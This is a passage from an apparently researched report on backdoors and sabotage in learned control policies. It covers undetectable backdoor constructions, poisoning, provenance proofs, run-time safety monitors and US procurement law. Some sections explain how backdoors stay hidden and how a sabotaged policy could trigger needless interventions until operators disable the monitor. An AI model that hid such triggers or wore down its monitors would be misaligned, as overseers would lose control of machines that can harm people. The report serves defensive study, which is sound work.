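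The proof is by contradiction. Anyone who could reliably distinguish the rigged random numbers from genuine ones could use the same method to solve a problem that cryptographers believe no efficient algorithm can solve. "Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. In the main version of the proof, the problem is Continuous Learning With Errors, which is at least as hard as certain problems about finding short distances in high-dimensional grids called lattices. In a second version, the problem is finding a faint pattern in a few coordinates of noisy data.

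Nobody has proved that these problems are hard, so an algorithm that is efficient in this strict sense could overturn the result. If an algorithm were only faster than today's, the theorem would still hold, though the trainer might have to use larger networks to avoid detection. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, July 2026) still relies on the hardness of lattice problems, which is also the basis of encryption designed to resist quantum computers.

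They report a different weakness in the lattice construction from 2022. A skilled outsider without the secret can efficiently find input changes that work better than the trainer's own. The backdoor is still undetectable, but it gives the trainer no power that a skilled outsider lacks.

Their own backdoor gives the trainer such a power through a secret list of numbers, z. Adding z to any input x leaves the network's output almost unchanged, although x and x + z are very different inputs. In a machine, this would be a planted blind spot. If the network's first layer compresses its input heavily, even an inspector with unlimited computing power could hardly distinguish the rigged weights from weights without the backdoor. Finding a comparable pair of inputs without z would require solving a lattice problem.

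The theorem covers any efficient training algorithm, which would include reinforcement learning, but it restricts the network. The first layer must be random and frozen, and the later layers must neither magnify nor shrink differences between their inputs too much. Ordinary policies train their first layer, so the theorem does not cover them. The saboteur would probably also need to set the digital input almost exactly, and a printed patch in front of a camera could not do that.

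Other researchers are extending the idea to ordinary networks. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that the 2022 proof depends on knowing the distribution of honest weights, which nobody knows for a pretrained network. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) applies related methods to modern image networks, including transformers. Bogdanov and colleagues note that such work relies partly on experiments and does not meet their own standard of undetectability. Undetectable backdoors are therefore a plausible but only partly proved danger for image recognisers of the kind that guide some drones, and a more remote one for most RL policies.

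### What a saboteur can hide by poisoning alone

In all these constructions, the saboteur trains the network or edits its weights. Someone who can only contribute data has less power. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves this for backdoors that enter training only through the labels of the poisoned examples.

Let V be the saboteur's secret rule, with V(x) = 1 if input x contains a trigger and 0 otherwise. The saboteur labels m examples according to V, and ordinary training on them produces a network that misbehaves exactly when V(x) = 1. Since this training has learned V from the examples, a defender who has m examples labelled in the same way can run the same training and obtain a network that recognises triggers just as well. If V is too complicated to learn efficiently from examples, the saboteur's own training will fail too.

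Kaneko tested this on four language models. When the secret rule depended on a single hidden position in the input, the attack and the defender's reconstruction became more accurate together as the number of examples grew. When the rule was as hard to learn as a cryptographic problem, neither did better than chance.

The theorem helps a defender who has already seen the backdoor triggered. After several incidents, an operator could train a recogniser for the trigger and block new variants of it. A buyer who has never seen the trigger has no labelled examples, so the theorem does not help them decide whether to accept the policy. It also does not apply if the supplier controls the random numbers or edits the weights.

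### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024), which shares two authors with the 2022 proof, shows that a buyer can sometimes remove a backdoor without detecting it. The paper compares this to washing hands, which removes germs that nobody can see and does no harm if there are none.

They illustrate the idea with a program that does arithmetic and keeps only the remainder after dividing by some number. Suppose it keeps only the last two digits and gives wrong answers to a random 15% of questions. A user who needs 27 + 45 can avoid asking directly:

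1. Pick a random number, say 80.
2. Ask for 27 + 80, which gives 7, and for 45 − 80, which gives 65.
3. Ask for 7 + 65, which gives 72, the correct answer.

All three answers will be right about 61% of the time. If the user repeats the procedure with new random numbers and takes the most common result, the chance of error quickly becomes tiny. A saboteur who rigged the answer to 27 + 45 would gain nothing, because the user never asks for that sum.

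The same approach works on a network if the correct answer for one input can be calculated from the correct answers for random other inputs. Goldwasser and colleagues prove this for correct answers that are close to a linear or polynomial formula, and for some yes-or-no rules such as shallow decision trees. The method needs no access to the weights and makes no assumption about what the saboteur did.

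A plant controller that makes small adjustments around a fixed temperature might be close enough to linear, but engineers could usually write such a controller by hand. No known formula links the right steering angle for one camera image to the right angles for a random set of other images. Goldwasser and colleagues describe their results as preliminary.

Adding random noise to the input is a simpler defence. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* proves that this can neutralise a backdoor if the buyer knows how much the trigger changes the input, but a saboteur who expects the noise can use a larger change.

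### A provable filter for reinforcement learning

In 2022, Bharti and colleagues published a defence designed for RL policies and proved that it works under certain conditions. It filters each observation before the policy receives it. The operator first runs the policy in a trusted environment without triggers and records the observations. The method uses these records to identify the safe subspace, which contains the combinations of readings that normally occur together. It then replaces every later observation with the nearest one in that subspace.

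Suppose a vehicle has two laser sensors side by side that always give equal readings in the clean yard. The safe subspace is the set of all equal pairs, and replacing both readings with their average gives the nearest equal pair. If the true readings are (5, 5) and a trigger adds 2 to one and subtracts 2 from the other, the vehicle measures (7, 3). The filter turns this back into (5, 5), so the policy never receives the trigger. If the trigger adds 2 to both readings, the vehicle measures (7, 7), which the filter leaves unchanged.

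The theorem guarantees that the filtered policy's return stays within a chosen distance, h, of the best possible, even with the trigger present, if the number of clean observations is of the order of

D / ((1 − γ)⁴ × h²)

D is the number of readings in an observation and γ is the discount. With γ at 0.99, dividing by (1 − γ)⁴ multiplies the requirement by 100 million, so few operators could collect enough data to satisfy the theorem. In practice the filter needs much less data. *ORAN-DEFEND* (2026), which applies the same type of defence to software that manages mobile-phone networks, normally collects 2,048 clean observations but restored full performance with eight.

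The guarantee depends on the trigger lying entirely outside the safe subspace. *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space* tested Bharti and colleagues' filter in Breakout with 32,768 clean observations. The filter neutralised a simple trigger but let through one made from normal elements of the game, and the policy responded to it. The filter would probably also let through a trigger such as a formation of bystanders or two passing cars, so it is best suited to patches and altered sensor values that do not occur in normal use.

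### Proving which data went into a policy

If nobody can be sure of finding a backdoor in the finished policy, the buyer can instead ask for proof of how the supplier trained it. The basic form is a signed lineage record, in which the supplier lists the training settings and a hash of each file used or produced, including the data, simulator, training code, starting weights and finished weights. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. If another firm supplied the data, that firm's signed record covers the earlier steps.

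A supplier can commit to a dataset with a single hash by hashing each recording, then repeatedly hashing the results in pairs until one remains. To prove later that a particular recording was among a million, the supplier needs to reveal only about 20 other hashes. If the supplier changed the dataset after publishing the final hash, the mismatch between the two would reveal the change.

However, a signed record proves only what the signer stated. An auditor could repeat the training to check whether the listed data produced the listed weights, but *ExclaveFL* (2024) notes that this can be expensive and may not yield the same model. Rounding is one reason the model may differ. A computer that keeps three significant digits and adds 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 from left to right gets 100, because each 0.4 is rounded away. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 101. Graphics processors add thousands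 of numbers at once, in an order that can vary between runs and between types of chip.

RL magnifies these differences. A tiny change in one weight can alter an action, so the simulator returns a different state and all later training data differs. An honest supplier's policy might therefore fail a simple comparison.

*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) proposes handling rounding differences between chips by calculating at higher precision than the result needs and then rounding in a controlled way. The trainer records which way it rounded borderline values, and an auditor with a different chip rounds them the same way. Both should then obtain identical weights, so any remaining difference is evidence that the trainer departed from the agreed procedure.

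### Checking the training without repeating all of it

In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) looked for checks that need less computation. They define a proof of training data as evidence that would convince a verifier that particular weights resulted from training on particular data. The trainer saves copies of the weights during training and commits in advance to the random seed, the number used to generate all the computer's random choices. The verifier can then rerun selected stretches of the training. It can also test whether each saved copy does unusually well on the data the trainer claims to have just used, because networks tend to fit recent examples more closely for a while.

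*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) identifies two drawbacks. The trainer must show the verifier its data, weights and code, and the method requires all the data to be known before training, which rules out ordinary RL. A developer could in principle commit to the simulator's code and random seed instead, and let the auditor regenerate the data. That would work only if the auditor could reproduce every rounding choice in both the simulator and the network.

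Spot checks are unlikely to catch a saboteur who cheats only once. If 1% of the recorded training steps are false, an auditor who recalculates 300 random steps has about a 95% chance of finding at least one. If the saboteur edits the weights in a single step out of a million, the chance is 0.03%. *Training Witnesses* (2026) addresses this problem. It treats training as a tape on which each step takes the current weights and a batch of data and produces the next weights. A step is invalid if the agreed program would have produced a different result. The protocol uses compact summaries to tie the weights to the tape, so that a saboteur cannot break the tape's continuity in only a few places. An auditor can then rely on a small random sample.

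The other obstacle is secrecy, since a defence company may refuse to show an auditor its flight data. A zero-knowledge proof lets someone prove that a calculation was correct without revealing the numbers in it. In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), the trainer commits to the data and a list of its sources, then proves for each training step that the batch came from that data and that the update followed the agreed program. The protocol combines the proofs for each step into one short proof. It covers training a small set of weights added to a language model, which is much less work than training a whole network.

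*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, describes zero-knowledge proofs of training as prototypes whose developers are still measuring which parts take the most computation. It also describes ZkAudit, in which a supplier commits to its data and weights and can later prove its answers to an auditor's questions about them. If investigators found after an incident that a particular patch triggered a drone's backdoor, they could ask every supplier to prove, without handing over its data, whether the patch appeared in it.

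Any of these protocols must also control the random numbers used in training. In both the 2022 construction and that of Bogdanov and colleagues, the dishonest trainer uses the right data and algorithm and tampers only with the randomness. A proof that covers only data and code would certify both backdoored models as honestly trained. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* lists three remedies: the buyer can supply the random numbers, the trainer can prove that it drew them fairly, or several servers can generate them jointly, which is safe if at least one server is honest.

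### A faithful record of poisoned training

A perfect proof of origin shows that the stated inputs produced the policy, but not that those inputs were free of poisoned data. If a public dataset contained Bühler and Schutera's three poisoned recordings, a developer could hash the dataset, sign the record, use random numbers supplied by the buyer and prove every training step, and the arm would still lock up when it received the trigger word.

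The record still forces the saboteur to put the sabotage in the inputs the developer declared, where someone can look for it. Once investigators find a poisoned input, they can also check the records for other policies that used it.

Reliable records of origin could make voting more effective too. COPA assigns recordings to parts without regard to who made them, so a supplier with a few hundred recordings can have some in all 50 parts. If the developer instead put each supplier's recordings in a separate part, a dishonest supplier could corrupt only one vote, however many recordings it poisoned. This would require enough independent suppliers, each with enough data to train a competent policy, and a way to stop one firm from posing as several. A developer that uses driving logs from many operators might meet these requirements, but one that trains everything in a single simulator could not.

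## Limiting the damage a sabotaged policy can do

No test, inspection, proof or training record can yet rule out sabotage, so the operator of a dangerous machine may do better to assume that the policy is sabotaged and limit what it can do. The operator then has to trust the equipment around the policy, but that equipment can be simple enough for engineers to read line by line.

Run-time assurance places a separate, verified monitor between the policy and the controls. The monitor overrides the policy when its commands are about to take the system outside safe limits. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) point out in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* that this safety guarantee holds whether the commands come from a neural network or a human pilot. The monitor therefore works without information about the sabotage's trigger or the policy's weights and training data. Engineers also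 do not have to verify the monitor again whenever the policy changes, which suits an air force that accepts frequent updates.

### Checking each action before it happens

The monitor repeats the same check many times a second:

1. The policy proposes an action.
2. The monitor predicts where that action would put the machine a moment later.
3. It calculates whether a fallback, such as full braking, could still keep the machine within its limits from there.
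4. If so, the action goes through to the controls. If not, the monitor blocks it and starts the fallback.

Step 3 is necessary because a machine can be within its limits but no longer able to avoid breaking them. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which has not hit the wall but cannot brake in time.

Suppose the yard vehicle has a backdoor that makes it drive straight ahead at full speed. It is moving at 6 m/s towards a crate 6 metres away. It can accelerate at 2 m/s² and brake at 4 m/s². The monitor checks ten times a second and must keep the vehicle at least 0.5 metres from the crate. A vehicle travelling at speed v with braking deceleration a needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop.

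| Moment | Distance to crate | Speed | Stopping distance | Room to spare |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Now | 6.00 m | 6.0 m/s | 4.50 m | 1.50 m |
| After one step of acceleration | 5.39 m | 6.2 m/s | 4.81 m | 0.58 m |
| After two steps | 4.76 m | 6.4 m/s | 5.12 m | −0.36 m |

The monitor allows the first step because the vehicle could still stop 0.58 metres short of the crate. The monitor blocks the second step and brakes, so the vehicle stops safely while the policy is still commanding full speed.

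The proof that this always works is short. Call a combination of distance d and speed v safe if

d − v²/(2a) ≥ 0.5

Under full braking the left side stays constant, so a vehicle that is safe when it starts to brake remains safe. The monitor allows an action only if it leads to another safe combination, and otherwise applies full braking. The vehicle therefore never leaves the safe set, whatever the policy does.

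The proof depends on the assumed braking rate. If wet grass halved that rate to 2 m/s², the vehicle would hit the crate at about 4 m/s. Engineers could make the monitor assume wet grass everywhere, but it would then limit the vehicle to 4.2 m/s at 5 metres from a crate, even on dry ground, where it could otherwise allow 6 m/s.

A monitor can use less cautious limits if it recalculates them from current conditions, but this takes more computing. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) does much of the calculation in advance. In a path-following test, its monitor kept the deviation below 1 metre with about one brief intervention per run. The check took 0.03 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst, within a 50-millisecond control step.

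### Simplex, filters and shields

Most of these systems follow the Simplex architecture, which pairs an unverified, high-performance controller with a simpler backup and a switch between them. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) write in *Neural Simplex Architecture* that the backup in the original design keeps control permanently once it takes over. Their version can return control to the neural network and retrain it in service.

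Returning control to the learned policy after an intervention makes sense if the policy made an ordinary error, but a sabotaged policy would drive at the same obstacle again. Retraining the policy in service gives a saboteur another training input to tamper with. Operators could compromise by returning control after one intervention and withdrawing it after several. If a vehicle normally needs one intervention per run, a run with ten deserves an investigation.

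*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) allows even the backup to be untrusted, by checking its plans while the machine is running instead of proving it safe in advance. In designs of this kind, the backup must propose a complete plan that ends somewhere safe. The monitor simulates the plan and stores it if it passes. If a later plan fails, the machine carries out the last one that passed. A faulty backup can then cause needless stops but not collisions, provided the monitor's model of the machine is right.

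A filter is gentler than a switch because it chooses the safe action closest to the policy's output, minimising (u − u_policy)² over all safe actions u. In the yard, it would at first brake at about 3.4 m/s² instead of 4 m/s².

RL researchers call such a monitor a shield. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) notes that shields can enforce rules written in temporal logic, a notation for what must always or never happen, and in what order. In LavaWorld, the shield would need only one rule, never to step into lava. That rule would stop the planted behaviour whether the trigger was an altered observation or a cross of lava squares. However, the sabotaged agent would keep trying to enter the lava until time ran out, so the shield would protect the agent, but the agent would not complete its task.

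Limits that a policy learns in training do not replace an external monitor. In *PNAct*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) planted backdoors in "safe RL" policies, which learn to keep a running total of harm below a limit. One simulated robot had a limit of 25, and its total averaged 22.9 in normal runs and 55.2 when the backdoor's trigger was present.

### Aircraft, cars and industrial plant

The X-62A, the converted F-16 that flew AI dogfights, for example, has "safety trips" that monitor more than 200 limits, according to The Air Current, an aviation news service. When the jet approaches one, the system disconnects the experimental controller, stabilises the aircraft and hands it to the safety pilot. The system was first proven in the late 1990s, and the Air Force's Test Pilot School left it unchanged when the AI arrived, so the people who trained the AI had no part in its design.

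In *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control*, air force researchers Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues (2022) analysed the hazards of a hypothetical test in which an RL policy flies a wingman into formation. The test adds a filter that prevents collisions and keeps the aircraft inside a permitted area. The safety trips back up the filter, and a pilot on board is the last line of defence.

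*Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), known as F3269, turns the idea into an engineering standard. The standards organisation ASTM wrote it mainly for drones. It divides the system into an input manager, a safety monitor, a switch and a recovery function, and one appendix works through a machine-learning autopilot. The standard allows the bounded function to be software whose source code the buyer cannot obtain, and lets suppliers upgrade it after approval with few changes to that approval. Both provisions suit a buyer of combat drone software. The monitoring components must meet the level of assurance that a safety assessment requires.

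Driverless cars use similar checks. Waymo has a separate onboard layer that examines planned trajectories. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes methods that check, before a manoeuvre begins, that the car will avoid collisions, stay within the road boundaries and have a workable fallback. The calculation is harder in traffic than in the yard because the stopping distance also has to allow for what other drivers might do.

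Industrial plants have used the same principle for much longer in interlocks. An interlock prevents two conditions from occurring together, such as a lift moving while its doors are open. The safest interlocks are "hard", which means they work without software. For example, a spring-loaded relief valve opens at a set pressure whatever the controller commands. The fifth premise of the argument for taking sabotage seriously is that the surrounding system may not contain the harm. Where engineers have fitted hard interlocks against every dangerous condition, this premise is mostly false for explosions and toxic leaks, though it may still be true for lost production.

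### What the monitor depends on

A monitor needs sensors that the saboteur cannot fool at the same time as the policy's. If the yard vehicle's trigger is a false reading from its forward laser, and the monitor uses that laser too, the reading that makes the vehicle accelerate also hides the crate from the monitor. A separate radar would still detect the crate. If the monitor gets the crate's position from a neural network trained on the poisoned data, that network may also contain a backdoor.

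Adding identical copies does not help. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) notes that redundant copies share design faults, and that using different algorithms or types of sensor reduces this problem. The monitor's code should also come from a different organisation, since an engineer who can sabotage a policy may also be able to alter a monitor stored in the same codebase.

The limits also have to be written in terms the monitor can check. This is easy for speeds, pressures, distances and map boundaries, but not for "attack only military vehicles", because the monitor would need another learned network to recognise a military vehicle.

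Limits can also conflict. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues describe an aircraft that is about to hit the ground and leave its permitted area at the same time. A system with a separate monitor for each limit might avoid the ground first and cross the boundary. Such conflicts may be rare in normal flight, but a sabotaged policy could be trained to steer towards them, so testers should search for them.

False alarms are another weakness. The F-16's automatic ground-collision system, Auto GCAS, takes over when the jet is about to hit the ground. During its development, one pilot said that a single unnecessary intervention would probably lead pilots to switch it off. To set its timing, researchers had pilots dive towards the ground and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable waiting. From the results, the designers concluded that an intervention would not annoy pilots if less than 1.5 seconds remained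 to avoid a crash. A sabotaged policy could provoke harmless interventions until the crew disabled the monitor. Operators can prevent this by treating frequent interventions as a reason to switch off the policy rather than the monitor.

The monitor also gives attackers another target. Its main advantage is that engineers can verify a few braking rules far more thoroughly than a neural network, but each exception they add to the rules reduces that advantage.

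### Sabotage that breaks no limit

Limits that keep a machine safe do not ensure that it does its job. Suppose a backdoor makes a strike drone aim five metres to the left of any vehicle that displays a certain pattern. The drone would miss every such vehicle while staying inside its permitted area and keeping its distance from friendly aircraft, so the limits that protect the drone and those around it would not stop the sabotage.

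A power-grid controller could do similar damage without causing an overload. If it left 5% of a 1,000-megawatt line unused whenever demand was high enough to fill it, the operator would lose 50 megawatts of capacity when it was most valuable. Engineers might assume, perhaps correctly, that training had made the controller cautious.

*Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* extends the monitor to the task itself, checking whether a high-level command would leave the vehicle able to pass its checkpoints, avoid restricted areas and stay within its remaining budget. A vehicle with enough battery for 10 kilometres, for instance, could not take a 6-kilometre detour that left it 5 kilometres from its destination. This would catch sabotage that wastes a great deal of time or energy, but would not catch the drone that misses its target by five metres. To catch that, the monitor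 would need its own way of finding the target, which would make it a second guidance system that someone else has to verify.

Operators can instead look for this kind of sabotage in strike results. If a drone normally hits 70% of its targets, five misses in a row should happen by chance in only about one in 400 sequences of five strikes. If sabotage lowers the hit rate only to 50%, a test with a 5% chance of a false alarm would need records of about 40 strikes to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop. In a war, jamming and bad weather also lower hit rates, and the operator may not find out where each drone landed. Commanders would probably learn of moderate sabotage only after losing many drones to it.

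### Many machines failing at once

Monitors usually protect one machine at a time, but a backdoor in shared weights can affect a whole fleet. If each of 150 combat drones had an independent 1% chance of failing on a mission, the air force could expect one or two to fail. If all 150 carried the same backdoor and met its trigger, nearly all could fail together.

The nuclear industry has faced a similar problem with ordinary software. *GURU* (2026) reports that the main concern about simultaneous failure in digital nuclear controls is software faults shared by every identical copy. The established defence is to use different designs. The U.S. Air Force could do this by dividing its drones among three suppliers of autonomy software, since its architecture allows one vendor's software to run on another's airframe. A backdoor in one supplier's policy would then affect about 50 of the 150 drones.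 The division would give much less protection if all three suppliers had trained in the same simulator or started from the same pretrained model.

Installing each update on a few machines first is a good way to find ordinary faults, but it would not reveal a backdoor that waits for a wartime trigger.

A fallback that is safe for one vehicle can also be harmful when thousands use it. If a thousand driverless taxis stopped in their lanes at once, they could block a city's ambulances. Similarly, if 10,000 buildings used the same learned cooling controller, and each could raise its demand by 200 kilowatts without exceeding its own limit, a shared trigger could add 2,000 megawatts of demand to the grid within minutes, about the output of two large nuclear reactors. A monitor in one building couldn't detect the combined surge because it has no data about the others. Grid operators hold reserves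 for sudden losses and surges, but someone also has to set a limit for the whole group, for example by making controllers wait a random time before large changes.

### When the fallback is dangerous

Braking is a good fallback in a yard, but a vehicle that stops under fire is an easy target, and an aircraft that levels its wings and climbs may be one too. Army Recognition's *U.S. Air Force's X-62A aircraft hosts Lockheed Martin's tactical AI* describes missile-evasion tests in which the AI manoeuvred at the limits of the aircraft's flight envelope. A monitor with wide safety margins would interrupt those manoeuvres.

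An air force therefore has to choose between narrow limits that reduce its drones' ability to fight and wide ones that leave a saboteur more freedom. Auto GCAS already gives pilots a version of this choice, with an optional mode for low flying that has smaller safety margins and provides less protection. Even without sabotage, an enemy who knew the limits could fly close enough to a drone to make its collision monitor break off an attack.

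Some limits remain useful in combat because they protect people rather than the drone. A drone should keep its distance from the crewed fighter it accompanies, and it should not release weapons outside a permitted area. The air force could enforce the second rule with a weapons circuit that has no power until a pilot in another aircraft closes a switch. Such measures could stop a sabotaged drone from bombing its own side, but they would not make it fight. The fifth premise therefore still holds for a combat drone's mission, even where it does not hold for the worst accidents.

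### Human supervisors

A person can notice things that no engineer wrote into a monitor, such as a drone that keeps missing, but can only prevent harm if there is enough time to act. If the yard vehicle's supervisor takes 1.5 seconds to react, the vehicle covers 9 metres before the brakes come on and another 4.5 while stopping. To stop it before it reaches the crate, the supervisor would have to start reacting at least 13.5 metres away, when an unsabotaged policy might also be heading towards the crate before turning.

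Aircraft leave even less time to intervene. The X-62A and a crewed F-16 came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed and they were flying straight at each other, they were about 1.1 seconds from a collision. The safety pilots' switch was valuable for slower problems, but they could not have relied on it at that moment.

An accident that Auto GCAS prevented in May 2016 shows that watching closely may not be enough. An F-16 student passed out in a hard turn over Arizona, and his jet fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than 10 seconds, so each second of delay took it about 900 feet lower. His instructor, watching from another aircraft, recognised the danger and radioed him three times to recover, but had no way to take control. Auto GCAS rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

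Supervisors also have to tell a planted manoeuvre from an unusual but legitimate one. The missile-evasion agent that lifted its crew out of their seats was working as intended. Even the X-62A's safety system is hard to judge in the moment. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, told The Air Current that after a safety trip "things still look like they're going bad initially". A remote operator has less information, and may have none if jamming cuts the link. If one operator supervises 20 drones and needs five seconds to take over each, a trigger that affects all of them leaves the last one uncontrolled for 100 seconds.

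Human supervision is most useful in slow processes. Temperatures in a distillation column can take minutes or hours to drift, which gives an operator time to notice, ask a colleague and switch to manual control. But the operator still needs accurate readings. Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, replayed recordings of normal operation so that operators would not notice the problem. A plant that relies on its operators to catch a sabotaged policy should therefore give them at least a few gauges whose readings do not pass through the control system.

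## What buyers and regulators require now

Few of the defences described so far are compulsory. As of December 2026, no rule in force in the United States, Britain or the European Union appears to require an independent examination of the data, simulators and pretrained parts behind a control policy. Congress has ordered the Pentagon to write security rules that would cover most of them, and the EU has passed a law that names data poisoning, but suppliers do not yet have to comply with either. Most official publications on the subject are advice, which suppliers can ignore unless a buyer writes it into a contract.

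### The framework Congress ordered for the Pentagon

The most relevant American provision is Section 1513 of the fiscal 2026 National Defense Authorization Act, the annual US defence policy law, in force since 18 December 2025. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), an entry in AGORA's database of AI laws, reproduces the text. The section requires the Secretary of Defense to develop a framework of cybersecurity and physical security standards for the AI that the department acquires. The framework must cover insider threats, tampering and supply-chain risks, including data poisoning. The department must then change its procurement rules, or take similar action, to require contractors to follow the framework.

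Section 1513 covers the finished model, source code, methods and algorithms, the data used in development, and the software used to evaluate whether the system is trustworthy. A reward function would presumably count as a method. The list does not mention simulators, but the definition extends to all components involved in developing the system, so it should include a simulator used to train a drone's policy.

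The section covers components more broadly than it covers the people who supply them. It applies only to organisations that have an agreement with the department to develop, deploy, store or host AI. The developer of a free simulator has no such agreement, and a firm that labels recordings for a drone company may not have one either. How the department writes the framework will determine whether the drone company must check what these outsiders supply.

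The department may also give control policies low priority. The framework must prioritize the most highly capable AI systems, which would probably mean large language models rather than a small network that steers a drone. But security must also be proportional to the harm that tampering could do, which is a reason to include the drone's network. When writing the contract rules, the Secretary must weigh the security benefits against how much the rules would slow AI development.

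Section 1513 sets no deadline for finishing any of this. Its only dated requirement was a status update to Congress by 16 June 2026, according to *CMMC for AI?* by the law firm Crowell & Moring (2026). The firm compares the framework with CMMC, the Pentagon's certification scheme for contractors' cybersecurity, which began with the fiscal 2020 act and became final in autumn 2025. At that pace, the AI framework would not bind contractors until about 2031, four years after the U.S. Air Force plans to choose the main software supplier for its combat drones. As of early December 2026, neither a finished framework nor a contract clause based on it appears to be public.

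A neighbouring provision has firmer dates but applies to the department rather than its suppliers. Section 1512, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), gave the Pentagon 180 days to adopt a department-wide policy on AI security. The policy must cover model tampering, supply-chain attacks and malicious code hidden in model files, and set standards for testing and auditing. The Secretary also had to report to Congress by 31 August 2026 on gaps in the department's defences and the risks of foreign models. Neither document appears to be public.

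The act's clearest rule concerns where a model comes from. Section 1532 bars the department from using or acquiring AI from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, its parent High Flyer, or certain countries, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). A buyer can apply this rule without technical inspection, just by checking who made the model. But an American company could train a policy on poisoned public data and still comply.

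Even a strict framework would be hard to enforce if the Pentagon could not inspect what it buys. In *The Business of Military AI*, Toh and Ayoub (2026) question whether the department can get the data it needs to check proprietary systems, and add that it has sharply cut back its central testing of major weapons. In October, Toh and Mullins (2026) similarly argued in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* that a military that licenses its AI has limited ability to oversee the models and the data behind them. The U.S. Air Force plans to license the software for its combat drones, so what it can inspect will depend on the licence terms.

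### The autonomous weapons directive

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, last revised in January 2023, is a binding internal rule on autonomous weapons. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise appropriate human judgment over the use of force. For some weapons, senior officials must approve the project before development starts and again before the weapon enters service.

The directive comes close to covering training-time sabotage. It requires developers to reduce the likelihood and consequences of failures, which it defines to include those caused by enemy infiltration of the industrial supply chain. It also applies the department's ethical principles for AI, one of which calls for auditable data sources and design procedures.

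However, a data source that can be audited may never be. The directive relies mainly on realistic testing, which can miss a planted trigger. Weapons that attack only targets an operator has selected are exempt from the senior review. A drone that uses learned guidance to follow a chosen vehicle over the last stretch of its flight would probably be exempt, although a saboteur could still train it to miss.

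Officials can also waive the review when the military need is urgent. The Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, counts a provision on autonomous weapons waivers and a new framework for assessing AI models among the most important AI measures in the fiscal 2026 act.

### The legal meaning of "supply chain risk"

Two statutes let the Pentagon exclude a supplier it suspects, without first finding a backdoor, on the grounds of "supply chain risk". The statutes define that risk differently.

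The older law, section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code, dates from 2010. It covers the risk that an adversary may sabotage a national security system, "maliciously introduce unwanted function", or otherwise subvert it. That phrase describes a planted backdoor almost exactly. The newer law, section 4713 of title 41, comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. It uses the same phrase, but it covers risk from "any person", and its final catch-all verb is "manipulate" instead of "subvert".

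Both statutes let the Secretary exclude suppliers but do not require the Secretary to check them. This power is useful against sabotage because the Secretary can act without conclusive evidence of a backdoor, which may be impossible to obtain. But the Secretary can also exclude a supplier when nobody has found anything wrong with its product. In 2026 the Pentagon used both statutes against an American company.

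### The Anthropic designation

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's large language model, Claude, since 2024. Anthropic's terms for military customers allowed work such as foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that the department's AI contracts permit "any lawful use". He met Anthropic on 24 February and gave it three days to agree. Anthropic refused, and on 3 March he formally designated the company a supply chain risk. The department ordered its offices to remove Claude within 180 days.

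The Pentagon argued that a private company should not have a veto over lawful military operations. In a memorandum, Under Secretary Emil Michael described Claude as a black box that could contain hidden biases or backdoors, and argued that Anthropic might disable it or change its behaviour during a war. He also cited an Anthropic executive's questions about the use of Claude in a military operation. In a later declaration, he wrote that Anthropic had wanted the department to call the company in real time for exceptions to its restrictions. As the litigation continued, the government relied less on the idea that Anthropic could switch Claude off remotely and more on the risk that it would deliver a poisoned update. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed a brief supporting the Pentagon, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) that a vendor that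 keeps control over lawful uses of a mission-critical system creates uncertainty for the military.

Anthropic replied that it cannot change a model, shut it down or see what users type into it after delivering it for military use. The restrictions existed only in the contract. Cloud providers and the department tested each new version before using it. The company considered Claude too unreliable for lethal autonomous warfare and said it had never objected to a particular military operation. It had also offered to help the department move to another supplier.

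Two courts reached opposite results, partly because they applied different statutes. In August, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic under the 2010 statute. Her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) held that this statute is directed at covert acts, not open disagreement about contract terms. She found no articulable reason to suspect that Anthropic would sabotage its model, and concluded that the government had retaliated against the company for criticising it. The evidence included an email Michael sent the day after the formal designation, saying the two sides were "very close" to a deal. The government had also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box AI model.

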